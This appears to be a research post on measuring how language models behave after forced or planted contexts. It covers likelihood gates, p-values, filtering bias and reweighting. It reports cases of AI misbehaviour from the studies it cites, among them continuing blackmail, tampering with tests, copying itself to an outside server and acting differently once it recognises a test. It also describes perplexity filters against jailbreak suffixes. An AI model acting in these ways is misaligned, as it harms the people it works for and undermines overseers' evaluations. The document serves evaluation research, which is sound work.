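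Newer models may do better because they are more inclined to return to good behaviour, which the test is meant to measure. They may also be better at recognising misconduct, detecting that someone else wrote the transcript, or realising that they are being tested. Wang and colleagues tested for detection by asking each model, after its reply, whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

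The 88% figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had no transcripts of egregious misconduct that Opus had written itself, and Opus might disown those just as often. The question also mentioned a prefill attack, which may have encouraged Opus to disown the transcripts.

A comparison with harmless tasks suggests that the misconduct accounted for much of the 88%. Wang and colleagues also ran harmless versions of the same kind of agent task and included Opus's own transcripts. When asked a similar question, Opus had a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, the same as guessing. A more detailed question raised it to 73.2%. If Opus could hardly distinguish its own harmless runs from other models', its near-uniform denials in the misconduct test probably depended more on what the agent had done than on who had written the text.

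The ability to detect foreign text also does not explain which models stop. Sonnet 4.5 flagged 99.7% of preference-benchmark texts rewritten as pirate speech, compared with 36.7% for Haiku 4.5, yet Sonnet was much more likely to continue the misconduct. This is weak evidence because the detection and misconduct tests are very different, but it goes against the simple idea that models refuse because they spot the planted text.

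A model might still be more likely to continue a course of action if it wrote the beginning itself. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4 would generally keep copying itself to an outside server once it believed it had begun. Anthropic described this as the model deferring too much to a past instance of itself. If newer models share this tendency and also treat the synthetic transcripts as not their own, the test would make them look safer than they are.

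The missing controls may become easier to obtain as models act in more real and simulated environments. Järviniemi and colleagues, for instance, could start from a transcript in which Mythos 5 had actually attacked outsiders. Until there are enough such runs, the test gives only a forced rate, with no natural or own-words rate to compare it with. Wang and colleagues also report no log-probabilities for the transcripts, so their results don't show whether models behaved differently after more probable transcripts.

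### A direct test of likelihood

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to measure the likelihood of individual forced texts and relate it to the gap each one causes. Okcu and colleagues come closest. They kept the wording almost constant, varied how strongly the model favoured another move, and found that stronger confidence went with fewer switches (a rank correlation of −0.42). But confidence also rose as the reasoning progressed, and the correlation shrank to −0.18 after they controlled for position. They measured the probability of an action, not of the inserted sentence, and had no sentences written by the model itself for comparison.

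The experiments above suggest how to run a direct test. The blackmail scenario would suit it because open models blackmail often enough to provide natural examples.

1. Choose an open-weight model and collect reasoning traces from it. Pick positions from which the behaviour follows in, say, 20% to 80% of continuations, so that the rate can move either way.
2. Fix one decision for each position, such as doubting that a particular email will work. Sample several hundred next sentences and keep those that express exactly this doubt. These are the matched self-written contexts.
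3. Have people and other models reword the same doubt in many ways. Discard any version that a judge, who doesn't know its source, thinks adds or changes an idea.
4. Compute the surprisal of every version at its position. Select versions at several levels, from the middle of the self-written range to perhaps 40 nats above it, with similar numbers of tokens at each level.
5. Insert each version and sample 100 continuations. The rate after that version, minus the average rate after the self-written sentences, is the error caused by its wording.

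When the decision is fixed, versions at the same position differ only in style surprisal. The evaluator can then plot the error against style surprisal, comparing only versions at the same position.

Both the direction and the size of the error matter. If unlikely wording raises the rate at some positions and lowers it at others, the average error could be zero even though single results are unreliable. The average size of the error, however, is never zero in practice, because chance alone moves a rate based on 100 continuations by about 4 percentage points on average when the true rate is 50%. The right baseline is therefore how much the rates for individual self-written sentences differ from their average.

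Detecting a correlation of 0.2 between surprisal and error with 80% power takes about 194 independent texts, or 19,400 continuations. Several versions at one position are not fully independent, so the number needed would be higher. The model should also be fairly large. In G. and Lindsey's comparisons, models of about 2 billion parameters showed almost no drop in entropy on their own text, while models of about 70 billion showed a drop of 0.1 to 0.4 nats. A null result from a very small model might not apply to the models that evaluators care about.

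A second version of the test would keep the wording natural and vary the decision. At each position, the evaluator would group the model's next sentences by the decision they express, estimate how often each decision occurs, and measure the behaviour that follows. This would show whether rare decisions lead to unusual behaviour even when the model writes them itself. Any such behaviour would be a real property of the rare state, so rejecting those texts for high surprisal would remove the cases the evaluator wanted to study.

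An evaluator could run an easier pilot on EleutherAI's public data by checking, for each source and length, whether the more probable passages led to more exploits. That would avoid comparing Qwen's abrupt openings with Claude's gentler ones. However, the data have only one to three continuations per passage in each condition. The passages also differ in what they propose as well as in wording, so a correlation would not isolate the effect of wording.

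## Setting a threshold and deciding what to do with texts that fail it

No experiment has yet shown how surprising a forced context can be before it distorts the model's behaviour. An evaluator can still set a threshold for accepting or rejecting forced contexts, based on how unusual a context's score would be for the model's own writing.

### Ranking the text among the model's own

The gate can use the forced text's rank among samples of the same length that the model wrote at the same point. Suppose there are 999 samples, and 4 of them score at least as high as the forced text. Then

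p-value = (4 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) = 5/1000 = 0.5%

The added ones count the forced text itself. A text that the model had written would rank this high only 5 times in 1,000. Without the added ones, the p-value would be zero whenever no sample scored as high as the forced text, which would overstate the evidence. *Exact testing with random permutations* derives the same formula for tests that shuffle data at random.

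A 5% gate rejects every text with a p-value of 5% or less, so it also rejects about one in 20 of the model's own texts. With n samples, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a 1% gate can't reject any text unless n is at least 99.

More samples also make the gate more dependable. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that the guarantee holds on average over many sets of samples, while a given user has only one set. With 99 samples, a nominal 5% gate could easily reject between 1.7% and 10% of the model's own texts. With 999, the range narrows to between 3.7% and 6.4%.

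The evaluator has to choose the score without looking at how these samples rank. *ConfHit* (2026) states more generally that any fitting of the score must be independent of the data used for the ranking. Trying several window lengths and keeping the one that makes the forced text look best would violate this condition.

### What a pass means

The ranking tests whether the forced text could have come from the model at that point. A low p-value is evidence that it didn't, while a high one means only that the text wasn't unusual by this score.

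A coding agent might decide to tamper with the tests in only one of 1,000 runs. In a 100-token plan written in the agent's own style, that decision adds 6.9 nats to the total surprisal. If the surprisal has a variance of 1 at each position, the totals for the agent's own texts have a standard deviation of 10 nats, so the decision raises the total by less than one standard deviation. A gate that rejects the 5% of the agent's own texts with the highest totals would therefore reject only about 17% of such plans. This suits an evaluator who wants a rare decision in natural wording, but passing the gate is almost no evidence of how often the agent would make that decision.

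To test the wording alone, the evaluator can rank the forced text among the model's own texts that express the same decision. A 5% threshold needs at least 19 of the model's texts, and collecting them would take about 19,000 samples for the tampering plan.

A batch of texts gives more information than one. If the model had written 200 forced texts itself, a 5% gate would reject about 10. If it rejects 60 instead, the source is clearly off-policy, and some of the 140 that passed are probably off-policy too.

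Combining p-values needs care when many texts share one set of samples, as 150 rewordings of a single sentence would, because an unlucky set shifts all the p-values together. Bates and colleagues show that this invalidates Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values into one test. When there are many samples and three times as many texts, a nominal 5% test using Fisher's method gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

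The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still limits the average share of natural texts among those it rejects. To keep that average to at most 10% when testing m texts, the evaluator sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.1 × k ÷ m, and rejects the k texts with the lowest p-values. With 100 texts and 199 samples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5%, so the procedure rejects either no texts or at least five.

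### Filters for suspicious prompts

Likelihood gates for language models became popular in 2023 as a defence against attacks. Zou and colleagues had published an optimiser that found near-gibberish strings which made chat models comply with harmful requests when added to them. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) scored about 1,400 of these attacks with GPT-2, and nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

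However, some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of them were very short, and code, mathematics and misspellings also raised the score. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It detected 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in their test set, but none of the 23 human-written ones.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests with no gibberish attached. The filter caught nearly every attack, but it also rejected 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average. A version that scored 10-token windows rejected 8.9% on average and 16% for one model. The false alarm rate wasn't controlled because the threshold came from a different kind of text. Ranking each text against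 the model's own samples keeps that rate at a chosen level.

Later studies confirmed both weaknesses. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested an attack that raised the average perplexity in only 9 of 21 examples. Perplexity also varied so much between examples that any fixed threshold would have led to many errors. In Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked very well against unreadable attacks but poorly against readable ones. Forced contexts are nearly always readable, so a threshold designed to catch gibberish would accept almost all of them.

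### Masks in reinforcement learning

In 2025 and 2026, researchers who train models began to use likelihood gates to address a different problem, which is that the program that generates the training text and the one that computes the updates can assign different probabilities to the same token. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* limits how much weight such a token can have. Other researchers discard, or "mask", whole responses. The training library verl offers both methods as separate options.

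The rules for masking vary. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) discards a response if the ratio of the two programs' probabilities falls below one in 100,000 at any token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) tests the average log-ratio over the response, and discards a response that fails only if its reward was also below average. Li and colleagues use the largest divergence at any token, the average divergence, or both.

Li and colleagues discard the whole response, not just the mismatched token, because all the later tokens depend on it. Similarly, in an evaluation, leaving a strange word out of the score doesn't remove its influence on the model's continuation.

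They recommend monitoring the acceptance rate and keeping it above 70%, because a low rate suggests that the two distributions differ too much in general. This advice is also useful for evaluators. If most texts from a source fail, the evaluator should look for a better source before relying on the few that pass.

Numerical thresholds from training don't carry over to forced contexts. Li and colleagues trained stably with a limit of 0.05 nats on the largest divergence or 0.001 on the average, but they were comparing two copies of one model. Almost any text from a different model would exceed both limits. Rejecting a text also has different consequences. A training run can usually replace a discarded response, but an evaluator may have planted a strange text because the model so rarely produces one.

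### Choosing a gate

| Gate | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text perplexity | The log-probabilities of the forced tokens | The wording may be foreign throughout |
| Worst window | The same, plus a window length | One inserted passage may be odd |
| Excess surprisal | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | The texts come from contexts of varying predictability |
| Divergence from the source | Log-probabilities from the source as well | Another model wrote many texts |
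| Cap on the probability ratio | Control over how the source samples | The evaluator is generating new forced texts |

Jain and colleagues' results support using a window when only part of a text is suspect. They optimised attacks to have low perplexity as well as to make the model comply. These attacks nearly always passed the whole-text filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. For attacks of 5 to 20 tokens, a 10-token window worked best on average.

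An evaluator can combine gates, but each one adds false rejections. Two gates that each reject 5% of the model's own texts could together reject up to 10%, so each should reject only 2.5% to keep the total within 5%. A gate that rejects both suspiciously low and suspiciously high surprisal should split its 5% between the two thresholds in the same way.

A divergence gate based on an average log-ratio can miss differences that cancel out. Suppose the source assigns twice the model's probability to half the tokens in a text and half the model's probability to the rest. The average log-ratio is then zero. *CARM* (2026) proposes a response mask designed to deal with this. Li and colleagues suggest ½(ln ρ)² for finding the worst token, where ρ is the model's probability divided by the source's. In this example, that value is 0.24 nats for every token.

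Log-ratios for neighbouring tokens also tend to be correlated, so a text provides less evidence than the same number of independent tokens would. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared the log-probabilities of two models on the same documents and found that the median document's effective number of independent tokens was 74% of its actual token count. An evaluator who treated that document's tokens as independent would underestimate the standard error of its average log-ratio by about 14%.

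### Why a cap on each token is weak

A ratio cap limits how much more probable any token can be under the source than under the model. If the cap is α, the source probability q and the model probability p must satisfy q(token) ≤ α × p(token) at every position. An evaluator with access to both distributions can enforce this during sampling by lowering any source probability that exceeds its limit to that limit and giving the excess to tokens still below theirs.

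Multiplying the limits over n tokens gives q(y) ≤ αⁿ p(y) for every text y. Adding up the texts that express a decision Z gives the same limit for the decision:

q(Z) ≤ αⁿ × p(Z)

A cap of 2 per token allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, over 100 tokens. The source could produce a plan almost every time even if the model would write it only once in 10³⁰ runs. To limit the factor for the whole text to 2, the cap would have to be 2^(1/100), or about 1.007 per token.

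It is more practical to set a budget for the whole text. For example, the evaluator could allow a ratio of up to 2 at ten of the 100 positions and sample from the model itself at the others. The total factor is then at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Because the limit applies to every text, it also applies to the behaviour that follows:

natural rate ≥ forced rate ÷ 1,024

A forced rate of 60% would therefore imply a natural rate of at least 0.06%. With the factor of 2¹⁰⁰, the same forced rate would give a lower limit close to zero. The formula also gives no upper limit on the natural rate, because the source may rarely write the texts that most often lead to the behaviour.

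For a single handwritten text, q is 1, so the factor is 1 ÷ p(y). A forced text with a total surprisal of 60 nats has a factor of about 10²⁶, so this kind of budget is useless for it.

A fixed cap also affects some tokens more than others. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same difference in odds moves the ratio much further for an unlikely token than for a likely one. If the source gives a token three times the model's odds, the ratio is

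q ÷ p = q + 3 × (1 − q)

This ratio is 2.8 when q is 0.1 but 1.02 when q is 0.99, so a cap of 2 would affect the first token but not the second. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident. They base this on measurements of two programs running the same model, where the size of the difference in odds hardly depended on confidence. This may not hold for two different models. The plain ratio is still the right quantity for the limit on q(Z).

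### What to do with a text that fails

The evaluator should first read the failing text around its lowest-scoring tokens. If the cause is a hidden tag, a missing system prompt or a badly split token, the evaluator should fix the string and score it again. Otherwise, what to do with the text depends mainly on whether the low scores come from its wording or from the decision made in it.

If the evaluator wants to test the decision and only the wording is at fault, the text should be rewritten. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase incoming prompts as a defence, but because this could make the model's answers worse, they suggested paraphrasing only the prompts that a filter had flagged. If another model paraphrases a forced context, the style is still foreign to the model under test, and Wang and colleagues found that such rephrasing made Claude models more likely to disown a text. The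 model under test should therefore do the rewriting, with a few of its ordinary replies as examples, and a judge should check that the decision hasn't changed.

Rewriting a text repeatedly until it passes makes the threshold less meaningful. If each attempt has a 20% chance of passing, at least one of five attempts will pass 67% of the time, even if none of them is any more natural to the model. In the blackmail experiments, the AI agent could look up the likelihood of the sentences it wrote, but they still had less effect than sentences the model had written at that point. Limiting the number of attempts in advance and checking the final version with a second score both help.

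Resampling is better when the model makes the decision often enough. The evaluator samples the model's own text at that position and keeps the samples that express the decision. If several qualify, the evaluator should choose one at random, since the most probable one is likely to be unusually bland. Resampling is less suitable when the forced text must contain particular facts, because the model may rarely include all of them.

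An evaluator should keep the text and flag it if the surprise comes mainly from the decision itself, or if the model will face such text in real use, as with an attacker's prefill. Jain and colleagues similarly thought perplexity filters would be more useful if they sent suspicious prompts for further checks instead of discarding them. The report can give the rate for all the texts and the rate for those that passed. If the two rates differ, rerunning the flagged texts in the model's own wording would help show whether style is the reason.

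Dropping a text makes sense when it is too garbled to repair, or when the evaluator has many interchangeable texts and the failure is unrelated to the behaviour under study. Even then, the evaluator should report how many texts they dropped and why, because removing unlikely contexts can bias the results.

### Fixing the rule before seeing the results

An evaluator who sees the results first can choose a threshold that gives a convenient answer. Suppose a behaviour follows 60 of 200 forced texts (30%). A 1% threshold keeps 160 texts, and the behaviour follows 44 of them (27.5%). A 10% threshold keeps 100, and the behaviour follows 16 of them (16%). A developer who wanted a rate below 20% could easily find reasons to prefer the 10% threshold.

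Applying the gate only to unwelcome results is worse. Suppose 60 of 200 texts led to the behaviour, a rate of 30%, and the gate rejects a fifth of texts regardless of what follows. Applying it to every text leaves the rate at 30% on average, but applying it only to the 60 lowers the rate to 48 out of 188, or 25.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a similarly one-sided rule, masking only poorly rewarded responses, though it does so to stabilise training. *CARM* compared that kind of rule with masking all the outliers on a set of competition mathematics problems. The one-sided rule scored 60.3%, and masking all the outliers scored 75.6%.

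Before running the test, the evaluator should write down which score to use, the p-value threshold, the number of samples, the sampling settings, and what will happen to texts that fail. A separate set of pilot texts can help with these choices. Alon and Kamfonas, for example, tuned their thresholds on one set of prompts and reported results on another.

The 5% level is only a convention. It determines how many of the model's own texts the gate rejects, not how many misleading results it prevents. Where possible, the evaluator should run every text, including those that fail, and report the rates at the threshold chosen in advance and at several others. If the evaluator later finds a software fault, such as a hidden tag, they should fix it in all the texts, including those that passed, and rerun them.

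## How discarding unlikely contexts biases the results

A gate's threshold determines how many of the model's own texts it rejects, but not how many of the evaluator's forced contexts it rejects, or which ones. A well-behaved model seldom starts to misbehave, so contexts that open with misconduct tend to be the least likely ones in the test. The gate can therefore remove the contexts the evaluator most wanted to study, leaving an easier test on which to measure the rate of misconduct.

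### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 forced contexts. In 800 of them, the agent has done something mildly wrong, such as skipping a check, and it later misbehaves 2% of the time. In the other 200, it has done something severe, such as switching off the logs, and it later misbehaves 30% of the time. A gate keeps 90% of the mild contexts and 20% of the severe ones.

| | Mild | Severe | All |
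|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Expected cases of misbehaviour | 16 | 60 | 76 (7.6%) |
| Contexts the gate keeps | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| Expected cases among those | 14.4 | 12 | 26.4 (3.5%) |

Discarding unlikely contexts more than halves the rate, although the agent behaves the same way after each context. The rate falls only because severe contexts make up 20% of the full set but 5% of the filtered set.

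The size of the bias has a simple formula. If k is the chance that the gate keeps a context, and r is the rate of misbehaviour after it, then

filtered rate − full rate = covariance of k and r ÷ average of k

The covariance is the average of k × r minus the product of the two averages. Here it is 0.0264 − 0.76 × 0.076 = −0.0314, and dividing by 0.76 gives a bias of −4.1 percentage points. The bias is zero if whether the gate keeps a context is unrelated to what the model does next. It is positive if the model is more careful after severe contexts than after mild ones. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted planted reasoning much more often on questions about ethics and power than on questions about everyday tastes, so a gate that removed the high-stakes questions would make it look easier to sway.

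The survival rates in the example are invented, and a real gate could bias the result less. A single rare decision in a long plan, written in the agent's own style, barely changes the plan's total surprisal. A 5% gate on the total would keep about 83% of such plans, by the earlier calculation. If it also kept 95% of the mild contexts, the filtered rate would be 7.0%, close to the true 7.6%. The bias is larger when severe contexts contain several unlikely steps, or when the gate uses the least likely token or the worst window. It could be largest in tests like the misalignment-continuation test of Wang and colleagues, where another model wrote all 500 transcripts. A strict gate might reject nearly all of them and leave the evaluator with no result.

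Filtering leaked benchmarks raises the same problem, except that the filter removes likely text instead of unlikely text. A model tends to assign an unusually high likelihood to test questions that were in its training data, so some evaluators drop the questions that look memorised. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) derive the score on the remaining questions as a mixture of two groups, as in the table. They warn that the remaining questions may not represent the original benchmark, especially if the filter also removes many clean ones.

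### Comparing models

Suppose a second model behaves exactly like the first after every context, but assigns higher likelihood to severe contexts. Its gate keeps 60% of them, or 120, along with the same 720 mild ones. Its filtered rate is (14.4 + 36) ÷ 840 = 6.0%, compared with 3.5% for the first model. A reader would conclude that the first model is much safer, even though the rates differ only because the gates kept different sets of contexts.

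The preference benchmark has a similar filter, but it selects by consistency instead of likelihood. It keeps only the questions each model answers consistently, and the sets for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3 are small enough that they may have no questions in common. The filter also biases the results toward resistance, the outcome under study, because Opus resisted more often on questions it answered consistently. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the models directly. Filtering even affected which models appear in the results, because each model needed at least 327 consistent questions and only 8 of the 22 that accepted prefills had that many.

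*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) studies how to make a model follow a passage that contradicts what the model believes. It builds each model's test from the items that model resists, so it warns that its results for three models don't form a shared benchmark.

Filtering with one model gives every model the same test, but the results then depend on which model did the filtering. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 18 language models on four sets of questions, after removing those that simple classifiers could answer from one model's internal representations. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models changed with the model used for filtering, and scores fell more for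 models built on the same base as the filter. Some of the changes in ranking were probably noise, since the filtered scores were close together. The filter also selected for difficulty, so the effects of a likelihood gate may differ in size.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Training can improve a filtered score without improving the behaviour it is meant to measure. Safety training makes a model less likely to write the first steps of misconduct, so the model also assigns a lower likelihood to first steps planted in its context. Suppose training reduces the share of severe contexts that pass the filter from 60% to 20%, but the model still continues the misconduct 30% of the time. Its filtered rate falls from 6.0% to 3.5% because fewer severe contexts are counted.

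The filtered rate can fall even when the behaviour gets worse. If the trained model continued after 45% of severe contexts instead of 30%, its rate on all 1,000 contexts would rise from 7.6% to 10.6%, but the filtered rate would still fall from 6.0% to 4.3%.

Starting misconduct less often is an improvement, but it belongs in p(Z), the estimate of how often the state arises. The forced test is meant to measure what the model does once it is in that state. If discarding unlikely contexts lets p(Z) affect the test score, a developer can't tell whether a change in the score comes from how often the model reaches the state or from what it does there. A developer who picks among training runs by the filtered score could end up favouring the model that assigns the lowest likelihood to the test contexts.

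### Trimming in causal inference

Economists and epidemiologists face a related choice when they estimate a treatment's effect without a randomised trial. They use the propensity score, the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. When the score is close to 0 or 1, nearly all the people of that kind are untreated or nearly all are treated, so there is hardly anyone to compare them with. For a group with propensity score e, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to

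1 ÷ [e × (1 − e)]

This is 4 at a score of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01. A few people with extreme scores can therefore make the estimate useless.

Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, propose as a rule of thumb discarding everyone with a score outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. An earlier and longer version, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), applies the method to a well-known data set on job training, dropping 2,363 of 2,675 people and reducing the variance by a factor of about 160,000. The result is a precise estimate of the effect on the remaining 312 people rather than on the original 2,675, which is the change the title refers to. *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (2017) also describes trimming as a change of target population. Trimming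 leaves the answer unchanged only under extra assumptions, such as the treatment having the same effect on everyone, an example from *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017). For a gate, the equivalent assumption would be that the model misbehaves equally often after every context.

The 2017 paper on high-dimensional data also warns that small imbalances can add up over many characteristics until the groups hardly overlap. Long forced contexts have a similar problem, because small differences at each token add up.

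The choice of population can greatly change an estimated effect. *Results of Multivariable Logistic Regression, Propensity Matching, Propensity Adjustment, and Propensity-based Weighting* (Kurth, Walker and colleagues, 2006) examined 6,269 stroke patients, of whom 212 had received a drug that dissolves clots. Depending on the method, the estimated odds of death with the drug were between 1.11 and 10.77 times the odds without it. The methods disagreed because they gave different weight to patients who were unlikely to receive the drug, and those who received it anyway often died. When the researchers excluded patients whose estimated probability of receiving the drug (their propensity score) was below 5%, every method gave a ratio of roughly 1, in line with randomised trials. This estimate was more credible for typical candidates for the drug, but it didn't cover the excluded patients.

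Crump and colleagues argue that trimming is worth some loss of generality because it gives a more trustworthy estimate for the people who remain. They choose whom to drop without looking at outcomes, and suggest reporting the trimmed estimate alongside the estimate for everyone. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* (2026) argues that poor overlap does not by itself justify estimating a different effect, because the effect on the whole population may still be the one of interest.

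An evaluator has less reason to trim than these researchers do. In the job-training data, some people had almost no comparable people in the other group, so their outcomes under the other treatment were nearly impossible to estimate. An evaluator can run the model after any forced context, however unlikely, and count the outcomes. The only doubt is whether the model would have behaved the same way after more natural wording, and the evaluator can reduce that doubt by rewriting the contexts and running the model again.

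### When keeping a context misleads

Some contexts are still bad enough to drop. Opus disowned about nine in ten of the texts that Wang and colleagues rewrote in extreme styles such as pirate speech. These styles may also lead a model to role-play. If an agent's context contained a plan in pirate speech to sabotage a project, we would learn little about what the agent does after forming such a plan itself.

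Evaluators have also begun to distrust results when a model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that if models recognise an evaluation and act on it, their behaviour there may no longer predict their behaviour in deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said it was being tested. Some researchers also filter replies. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) excludes incoherent answers before computing the misalignment rate. Excluding garbled output is reasonable, but it can add another bias if odd contexts cause both incoherence and misbehaviour.

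Removing misleading contexts doesn't necessarily correct the overall rate, however. In the worked example, suppose 150 of the 200 severe contexts are so badly written that the agent grows suspicious and misbehaves in only 4% of them instead of 30%. The expected number of cases is then 16 from the 800 other contexts, 15 from the 50 well-written severe ones and 6 from the badly written ones, for a total of 37 and a rate of 3.7%. If the evaluator drops exactly those 150 contexts, the rate is 31 ÷ 850 = 3.6%, because too few severe contexts remain. Both figures are about half the 7.6% that natural wording would have given.

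A small difference between filtered and unfiltered results is therefore weak evidence that the test is sound. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a similar problem with benchmark questions that had leaked into the training data. The researchers compared scores on the full benchmarks with scores on only the clean questions, those that hadn't leaked. They note that memorisation could have raised the full scores while the clean questions happened to be easier, so that the two effects cancelled out. They thought this unlikely because the differences were close to zero on so many benchmarks. An evaluator with a single set of forced contexts can't make that argument.

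### Ways to limit the bias

If the evaluator labels each context as mild or severe before applying the gate, they can compute a rate for each group and combine the rates in the original proportions:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%

This correction gives the right answer for both models in the worked example, even after the evaluator drops the 150 badly written contexts. It needs only the size of each group, whereas reweighting by likelihood needs a probability for every text. But it assumes that the contexts that pass the gate are typical of their group, as Chai and colleagues do in their derivation. If the gate keeps the mildest of the severe contexts, the corrected rate will still be too low. The corrected rate is also imprecise. With one run per context, 12 cases in 40 severe contexts give a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%, compared with 24% to 37% for 60 cases in all 200.

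An evaluator who has run every context can also report the results by score band, for example by sorting the severe contexts into fifths by surprisal and giving the rate in each. A steady 30% would suggest that unlikely wording makes little difference, while a sharp fall in the top band would be a reason to read those contexts. The bands alone wouldn't show why the rate fell, because the most surprising contexts may also describe worse conduct. With 200 contexts, each band would have only 40, so the evaluator would need several runs per context to detect small or moderate differences.

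Plotting the rate against the threshold shows how much the result depends on the gate. The table adds two more invented gates to the worked example. The lenient gate keeps 98% of mild contexts for both models, but only 70% of severe contexts for the first model and 90% for the second. The strict gate keeps 60% of mild contexts for both models, but only 2% of severe contexts for the first and 20% for the second.

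| Gate | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Lenient | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| Original | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Strict | 2.2% | 4.2% |

The two models have the same rate without a gate and different rates under all three gates, so the apparent difference in safety comes from the filtering. Medical researchers publish similar tables. *Tenecteplase versus alteplase for intravenous thrombolysis in acute ischemic stroke* compares two clot-dissolving drugs, first with no limit on each patient's weight in the analysis, then with two increasingly strict limits. The odds ratio for a good recovery moves from 0.68 to 0.81 and then 0.91, and the effective sample size for tenecteplase rises from 57 to 75. All three estimates have wide intervals that include 1, so the conclusion that there is no clear difference between the drugs doesn't depend on the limit.

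A curve gives the evaluator several answers to choose from, so the evaluator still has to name the main threshold in advance. Even a rule that ignores the direction of the result can bias the estimate. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma, Huang and Namkoong, 2025) simulates an analyst who always picks the threshold with the narrowest confidence interval. As overlap got worse, the estimate drifted away from the true effect.

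To compare models, the evaluator can score them all on just the contexts that pass every model's gate. If all the contexts that pass for the first model also pass for the second, both models score 3.5%. The comparison is then fair, but it covers only 40 severe contexts, and the model with the strictest gate largely determines which ones. Each added model can also shrink the shared set. If ten models each rejected an independent 10% of the mild contexts, only 35% would remain. The evaluator would have to recompute every model's score whenever a new model removed contexts, and results published in different months would not be comparable.

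Gating on style surprisal alone addresses the cause more directly, because it rejects odd wording without penalising a rare decision. If such a gate rejected 30% of the mild contexts and 30% of the severe ones, the filtered rate would stay at 7.6%. However, style surprisal is hard to measure for the decisions that matter most. The evaluator needs examples of the model making the same severe decision in its own words, and the model may never do so in any practical number of samples. The evaluator can check the gate by comparing the pass rates of mild and severe contexts. If the rate is much lower for severe contexts, either they are worse written or the decision is still affecting the score.

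Worst-case bounds show how much the rejected contexts could matter when the evaluator can't repair them and doesn't trust the results after them. Ma and colleagues divide a treatment effect into a part for people with enough overlap, which they estimate as usual, and a part for everyone else, which they only bound. In the worked example, the 760 contexts kept for the first model have 26.4 expected cases. The other 240 could add from 0 to 240 cases, so the rate for all 1,000 is between 2.6% and 26.6%. Sampling error aside, this range holds without further assumptions, but it is too wide to be very useful.

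Ma and colleagues narrow their bounds by assuming that similar people have similar outcomes. They then relax the assumption until the conclusion changes, and judge from the well-covered data whether so large a difference is plausible. An evaluator could do the same with a multiplier m. Suppose the rejected contexts would, in natural wording, lead to misbehaviour m times as often as the accepted ones of the same severity. The 160 severe and 80 mild rejected contexts then contribute m × (48 + 1.6) cases, and

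full rate = (26.4 + 49.6 × m) ÷ 1,000

The rate passes 10% when m reaches about 1.5. If the developer has promised to keep it below 10%, the evaluator has to argue that the rejected contexts are less than about 1.5 times as dangerous as the accepted ones. That claim is a judgement, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

Evaluators should always report what the gate removed, by category. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates pairs of conversations to test AI judges, does this well. It reports that 652 of its 1,200 pairs (54%) passed its filters, and breaks the results down by type of flaw. Only 17% of the pairs with a disorganised conversation passed, compared with 67% of those in which the assistant contradicted itself. The paper explains that the disorganisation had to be clear enough for an automatic check to confirm it, but not so obvious that every judge picked the better conversation.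 Readers can therefore tell that the benchmark contains few disorganised conversations, and that those it does contain are only moderately disorganised.

In the worked example, the evaluator would report in one line that the gate removed 80 of 800 mild contexts and 160 of 200 severe ones. This requires category labels and doesn't correct the 3.5%, but readers can use the counts to correct it themselves if the evaluator also publishes the rate for each category.

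## Reweighting results by likelihood

Importance sampling weights each forced context by how much more or less often the model would write it than the source did, whereas a gate gives every context a weight of one or zero. Unlikely contexts stay in the results with little weight, and in principle the weighted average equals the natural rate. In practice, the weights on long texts become so uneven that an evaluator can often get only a lower bound or a trend.

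### From the forced rate to the natural rate

The natural rate is Σ p(z) r(z). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(z) leaves it unchanged:

natural rate = Σ q(z) × [p(z) ÷ q(z)] × r(z)

This is now an average over contexts from the source. The evaluator draws n contexts from the source and runs the model once after each. Let h be 1 if the behaviour follows and 0 if it doesn't. Then

estimate = (1 ÷ n) Σ w h, where w = p(z) ÷ q(z)

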